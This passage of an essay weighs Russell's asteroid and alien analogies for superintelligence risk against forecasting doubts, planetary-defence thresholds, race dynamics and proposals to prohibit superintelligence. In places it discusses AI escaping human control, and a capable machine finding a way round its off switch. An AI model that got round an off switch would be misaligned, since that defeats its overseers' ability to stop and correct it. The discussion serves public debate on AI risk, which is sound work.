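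By 2025 Hinton was describing the aliens as distant again. According to *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating Alien Beings*, a summary of his interview with the podcast Keen On America, he argues that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. The summary puts superintelligence 5 to 20 years away, compared with 30 to 50 years in Russell's talk.

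The word "invasion" also implies that the aliens are hostile, whereas Russell had left their intentions open. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complain that many discussions of alien contact assume one particular scenario based on the author's own hopes and fears. Hinton's fleet is open to the same criticism, because he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent and says the number means "nobody's got a clue", while most people would expect far worse odds from an invasion.

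Hinton was still using the theme in 2026. MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* describes a lecture he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 26 May. In the abstract for another talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he promises to speculate on why the public is not more scared that AI will take over. Russell asked a similar question at Dulwich.

### Aliens and asteroids compared

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the alien analogy in chapter 1 to convey how large an event superintelligence would be, and the asteroid analogy in chapter 6 to answer the objection that it is too soon to worry.

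| | Asteroid | Aliens | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is coming | A lump of rock | Agents with aims of their own and greater abilities than people | Machines that pursue objectives, with greater abilities than people |
| Effect on people | Certainly harmful | Unknown, possibly good | Disputed, possibly very good or very bad |
| Notice | A date | Usually a date or a range of years | Forecasts that disagree |
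| Origin | Outside human control | Outside human control | People build it |
| Lead time | Roughly ten to twenty years | Unknown | Unknown |

The asteroid answers the "too soon" objection more cleanly than the aliens do. Everyone agrees that the impact would be terrible and knows when it will happen, so the only question left is when to start preparing. With the aliens, a listener can change the subject by replying that they may be friendly, or that thirty years of preparation would make no difference against a civilisation able to travel between the stars.

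But Russell's reason for starting early is that nobody knows how long the work will take, and the aliens fit that reason better than his asteroid does. Specialists can roughly estimate how long it would take to prepare for an asteroid. Nobody could do that for the aliens, because the right preparations depend on what they want. The alien version also answers Ng's complaint that he wouldn't know how to work on the problem. People expecting the aliens wouldn't know either, and most would probably start by trying to work that out. This is a guess about how people would react, and their efforts might still be useless.

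The alien version describes AI better than the asteroid version does. Aliens, unlike an asteroid, could discover a defence and find a way round it, as Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine to do with an off switch. Having more years to prepare is not enough in that case, because the solution also has to work against something more capable than the people who designed it.

The aim is also different, because the best outcome with AI, as with friendly aliens, is an arrival that goes well. People would lose nothing by deflecting an asteroid. But Russell and the three physicists thought AI might help end war, disease and poverty, so keeping it away for good could mean giving up a great deal.

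The alien version is misleading about where the danger comes from. Russell told his Dulwich audience that AI, "unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say". The aliens have formed their aims before anyone on Earth hears from them, so people can only negotiate or defend themselves, whereas the builders of an AI system can try to shape its aims. Hinton's own proposal, that engineers give AI systems strong maternal instincts towards humans, relies on this difference.

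## How AI differs from an asteroid

In Russell's example, astronomers have found the asteroid and worked out that it will hit Earth in 2069. Nobody can observe superintelligence approaching, and people have only forecasts of it. A sceptic can therefore accept everything Russell says about asteroids and still doubt that it applies to AI.

### Measured risks and estimated ones

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case for this doubt in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to a record of similar events (a reference class), deducing it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

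Asteroid scientists can use both records and theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones happen by extrapolating from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the historical record, and no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

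Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more. The median among superforecasters, who are trained in forecasting and good at it, was 0.38 percent.

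Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that they never go below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. Someone who rates one-in-a-million dangers at 1 percent could therefore have an excellent record.

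A forecast can still be useful without a good reference class. Numbers let people see when opinions change and by how much. Metaculus put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Policy makers also have to divide their attention between dangers, and a rough estimate of a large risk may help them do that more than an exact estimate of a tiny one. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events, which they consider far less unusual than extinction by AI.

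Refusing to use probability estimates doesn't eliminate guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. A reader makes the same complaint in a comment below the piece, saying that uncertainty "cuts both ways".

The physicist Max Tegmark, one of Russell's co-authors on the 2014 article about aliens, instead describes an asteroid that is not certain to cause disaster. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) imagines that half of all astronomers give a large asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He took the figure from a 2022 survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance. He writes that the most influential responses to AI have been denial, mockery and resignation,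 though you might expect humanity to "shift into high gear" and deflect such an asteroid.

Tegmark is surely right that people would not demand certainty before trying to stop an asteroid with a 10 percent chance of hitting Earth. But astronomers would have calculated that figure from an orbit anyone could check, and the AI researchers did not calculate theirs from anything comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the people who answered the survey may differ from those who ignored it. Tegmark's version shows that a danger can deserve early work before it is certain, but not that 10 percent is the right probability for AI.

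### How planetary defence handles small probabilities

Astronomers have had to decide how likely an impact must be before anyone acts. The International Asteroid Warning Network collects observations and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a UN-endorsed forum, plans the response in space. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* lists the thresholds its members accepted in February 2017.

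| Action | Chance of impact | Time until impact | Size of asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 1% | No limit given | Over 10 metres |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Within 50 years | Over 50 metres |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Within 20 years | Over 20 metres |

These rules apply Russell's principle about lead time. Mission planning can begin 50 years before a possible impact, when its chance is 1 percent, because several decades' warning leaves time to send a spacecraft to study the asteroid before anyone tries to move it. The spacecraft might also leave a radio transponder there so that astronomers could track the orbit more precisely. Preparing towns can wait until an impact is nearer and more likely.

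If the same 1 percent threshold applied to AI, the median expert's estimate in the 2022 tournament would be above it and the median superforecaster's below it. The comparison is rough because the tournament's forecasts extended more than 50 years ahead. A threshold that accounted for the damage would also be much lower for AI, because a 50-metre asteroid threatens at most a city or a region, while the forecasters were estimating the chance that everyone would die.

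A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. By late January 2025, its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 percent. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* records that 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for notifying all UN member states.

Passing the threshold did not lead to an emergency project. SMPAG met on 31 January, when the chance of impact was 1.3 percent, and concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action". On 5 February, at 1.6 percent, it called specific recommendations for missions premature. The chance peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell to 0.004 percent five days later. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear for the next century.

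The estimated chance of an impact can rise and then collapse as astronomers narrow the range of places where the asteroid could be on the day. In a simplified version, if that range is a line 100 Earth-widths long and Earth is somewhere on it, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. Better observations may shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths with Earth still on it, which raises the chance to about 3 percent. If further observations leave Earth off the line, the chance falls to almost nothing.

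SMPAG could wait because better information was coming within weeks and required only some telescope time. But this opportunity was brief, because the asteroid was going to fade from view in April 2025 and stay too faint to observe until 2028. If the danger had not gone away by April, waiting for new observations would have used up about three of the eight years left before the possible impact.

Other asteroids have taken much longer to rule out. Apophis, which is about 335 metres across, reached a 2.7 percent chance of impact after its discovery in 2004. Astronomers later ruled out impacts in 2029 and 2036, but according to ESA's *Apophis impact ruled out for the first time*, a small chance of one in 2068 remained until radar observations excluded it in March 2021. Apophis therefore still had a slight chance of hitting Earth in 2068 when Russell published his example of an asteroid due in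 2069.

Telescopes can't settle the question of AI risk as they can for an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, unlike with asteroids, there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI risk. They offer this as a reason to distrust the forecasts, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because a planner who waits can't count on a decisive observation in a few weeks. Planetary defence supports starting to plan while the danger is small and uncertain, but it doesn't support treating a 1 percent chance of impact as a certainty.

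### People are building the AI

Unlike Russell's asteroid, superintelligence will exist only if people build it. Yann LeCun finds this reassuring. According to Mogg's *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he told the BBC that even a highly advanced system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it".

Russell distrusts off switches for the reason given earlier, but LeCun's other suggestion does point to a real advantage. Unlike asteroid experts, AI developers can choose T, the number of years until the danger arrives. If they all waited to build superintelligence until the control problem was solved, the solution would be in time however long it took.

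That works only if somebody recognises that a system would be unsafe before it exists, and everyone able to build it then holds back. Suppose two companies each think their next system has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control. A company that stops alone gives up its profits, and the danger remains because its rival continues. So both may keep going even if each would prefer that both stopped. Tegmark thinks the leaders of AI companies have good intentions but can't easily resist this pressure, and writes that "no player can pause alone". He sums up the objection that China would overtake the United States during a pause as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first".

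In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares AI researchers who deny that human-level AI is possible to a bus driver with all of humanity on board. The driver admits that he is heading for a cliff as fast as he can, but promises that the bus will run out of petrol first. The comparison doesn't quite fit LeCun, who expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually. His position is more like promising to stop before AI becomes dangerous. That is a better plan if developers can recognise the danger in time and aren't racing competitors towards it.

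Russell also answers a sceptic who points out that nobody worries about black holes appearing near Earth. He replies that if most physicists were trying to make them, people would ask whether it was safe. The same reply works for asteroids. Open Asteroid Impact, a 2024 satire, imagines a firm that steers asteroids towards Earth for profit. An asteroid steered by such a firm would be much more like AI, because its owners would expect to gain from its arrival and might have competitors who wanted theirs to land first. People would still want somebody to work on deflection, but they would first tell the firm to stop, or at least to prove that it could land asteroids safely.

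The fact that people are building AI changes what they can do about the danger and moves the burden of proof towards the builders, but it doesn't make the danger less urgent.

Russell finds precedents for restraint in biology. In the 1970s, biologists who feared the effects of splicing genes from one organism into another agreed to a moratorium, and detailed safety guidelines followed. More than fifty countries later banned changes to the human genome that children would inherit. One Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos anyway, but Russell judged the restraint almost completely successful. He doubted that it would transfer easily to AI. Editing an embryo is an identifiable procedure that requires special equipment, in a field that governments already supervise closely. In 2019 he knew of no plausible way to limit general AI research.

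Human involvement also supports the sceptics' case in another way, because companies have commercial reasons to make AI systems that do what customers want, whereas an asteroid will not deflect itself. A comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that it is therefore hopeless to estimate how risky AI would be if no one did safety work, since some safety work is part of making a good product. That may reduce how much extra work is needed. But customers can only reward companies for fixing faults that show up in use, and the control problem concerns machines that it may be too late to correct when a fault appears.

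### What it costs to hold back

Deflecting an asteroid costs only money, while holding back AI also means going without its benefits. Whether the analogy applies therefore depends on what people propose to do about AI.

In 2019 Russell asked for research. He wrote that people who discuss misdirected objectives generally don't propose limits on AI research and only suggest paying attention to the harm that badly designed systems could do. He compared them to people who worry about leaks from nuclear plants and want better containment, not a ban on nuclear physics.

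He also thought critics who brought up AI's benefits had it backwards. If AI had no benefits, nobody would be spending money to build it, and if people fail to control the risks, they will not get the benefits. His example is nuclear power. Accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl severely slowed the industry's growth, and since 1990 new plants have opened at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. This is a good argument for safety research, which can proceed while AI development continues, but it helps less in deciding how long to postpone a useful technology.

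By 2025 Russell was supporting a stronger demand. On 22 October that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released a statement that gathered almost 65,000 signatures, including his. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes Russell as saying that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that it merely requires adequate safety measures.

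His description fits the condition about safety better than the one about public support. Under the statement, the prohibition would continue if the public did not want superintelligence, even if scientists agreed it was safe. Scientists could also take a long time to reach consensus, because experts disagree widely about the danger.

The asteroid analogy supports research on the control problem better than it supports restrictions on AI development. Such research resembles developing a way to deflect asteroids. It takes money and some researchers' time, but little is lost by starting early if superintelligence arrives later than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could probably accept much of this research, since they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and controllable systems are useful either way. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think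 a government needs better evidence than a disputed forecast before it limits what people may do.

The benefits lost by prohibiting superintelligence have to be weighed against the reduction in risk, and the asteroid analogy leaves them out. Suppose that a year's delay reduces the chance of catastrophe by Δp, that a catastrophe would destroy something worth L, and that the benefits people lose by waiting are worth B. Leaving aside the cost of enforcement, the delay is worthwhile if Δp × L is greater than B. An asteroid brings no benefits, so B is zero and almost any reduction in the risk is worthwhile. With AI, if a year's benefits were worth a thousandth of L, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Supporters of a prohibition think it would cut the risk by far more, while Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody knows.

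The statement's supporters also expect B to be small. The announcement recommends controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, and these tools would remain legal. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi argues that a reasonable version of the prohibition would not substantially affect AI development over the next few years, because it would cover only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. This argument was easier to accept when superintelligence seemed distant. If Patel is right about 2030, a prohibition would soon affect the leading companies' main work, and the benefits forgone would be larger.

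Russell's principle still supports drafting a prohibition on superintelligence early. Governments would need years to agree on a definition of superintelligence and a way to check that companies were complying, so they have to start before they know whether they will need the prohibition. Whether to impose it depends on the size of the danger and the value of the benefits.

### Whether people act early even on asteroids

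Russell is confident that people would respond to his asteroid with a worldwide emergency project. The record of planetary defence so far is mixed. In 2005 the US Congress ordered NASA to find, by 2020, 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, roughly the minimum size that could destroy a city. NASA missed the deadline, and twenty years after the order it had found only 44 percent, according to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that finishing would take another 30 years at the current rate.

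NASA is counting on NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, to speed up the survey by detecting the heat of dark asteroids that are hard to see from the ground. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that funding constraints delayed the telescope's planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. It could launch as early as September 2027, but it will need 10 to 12 years of operation to reach the survey's goal, so Congress would get its survey between 2037 and 2040, about two decades late.

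This doesn't refute Russell's prediction, which concerned an asteroid that astronomers had already found. People moved much faster once they had a particular object to worry about. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) counts more than 500 published observations of it from at least 63 observatories and other instruments. About eight weeks after its discovery, these observations had established how dangerous it was. But observing an asteroid is far cheaper than deflecting one, so the episode shows little about how governments would behave if they had to pay for a mission.

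The danger from AI is more like that from asteroids the survey has not yet found than that from 2024 YR4. It has not been specifically identified or dated, and a legislature can easily fund the search for it a little more slowly each year. People also tend to act after a demonstration. SMPAG set the minimum asteroid size for preparations on the ground as low as 20 metres because an asteroid of about 18 metres had exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, injuring more than 1,500 people. Russell notes that nuclear physicists did not need to write books explaining the danger of enriched uranium, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown it. A small disaster might also show the danger of AI, but there is no guarantee that the first disaster would be small.

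Russell's climate example shows the same kind of delay. If it is already too late to act, as he fears, then governments did too little with decades of warning. Cutting emissions, like holding back AI, requires competitors to give up something valuable, so climate change is a better guide than the asteroid to how people might respond.

Russell's argument can hold even if a society would ignore an asteroid until 2068, because it concerns when people ought to start. That society would be making a mistake, and the example would still show why. But the calculation of lead time has to include slow starts. If governments usually need ten years to take a warning seriously, a solution that takes 20 years to develop needs 30 years' notice.
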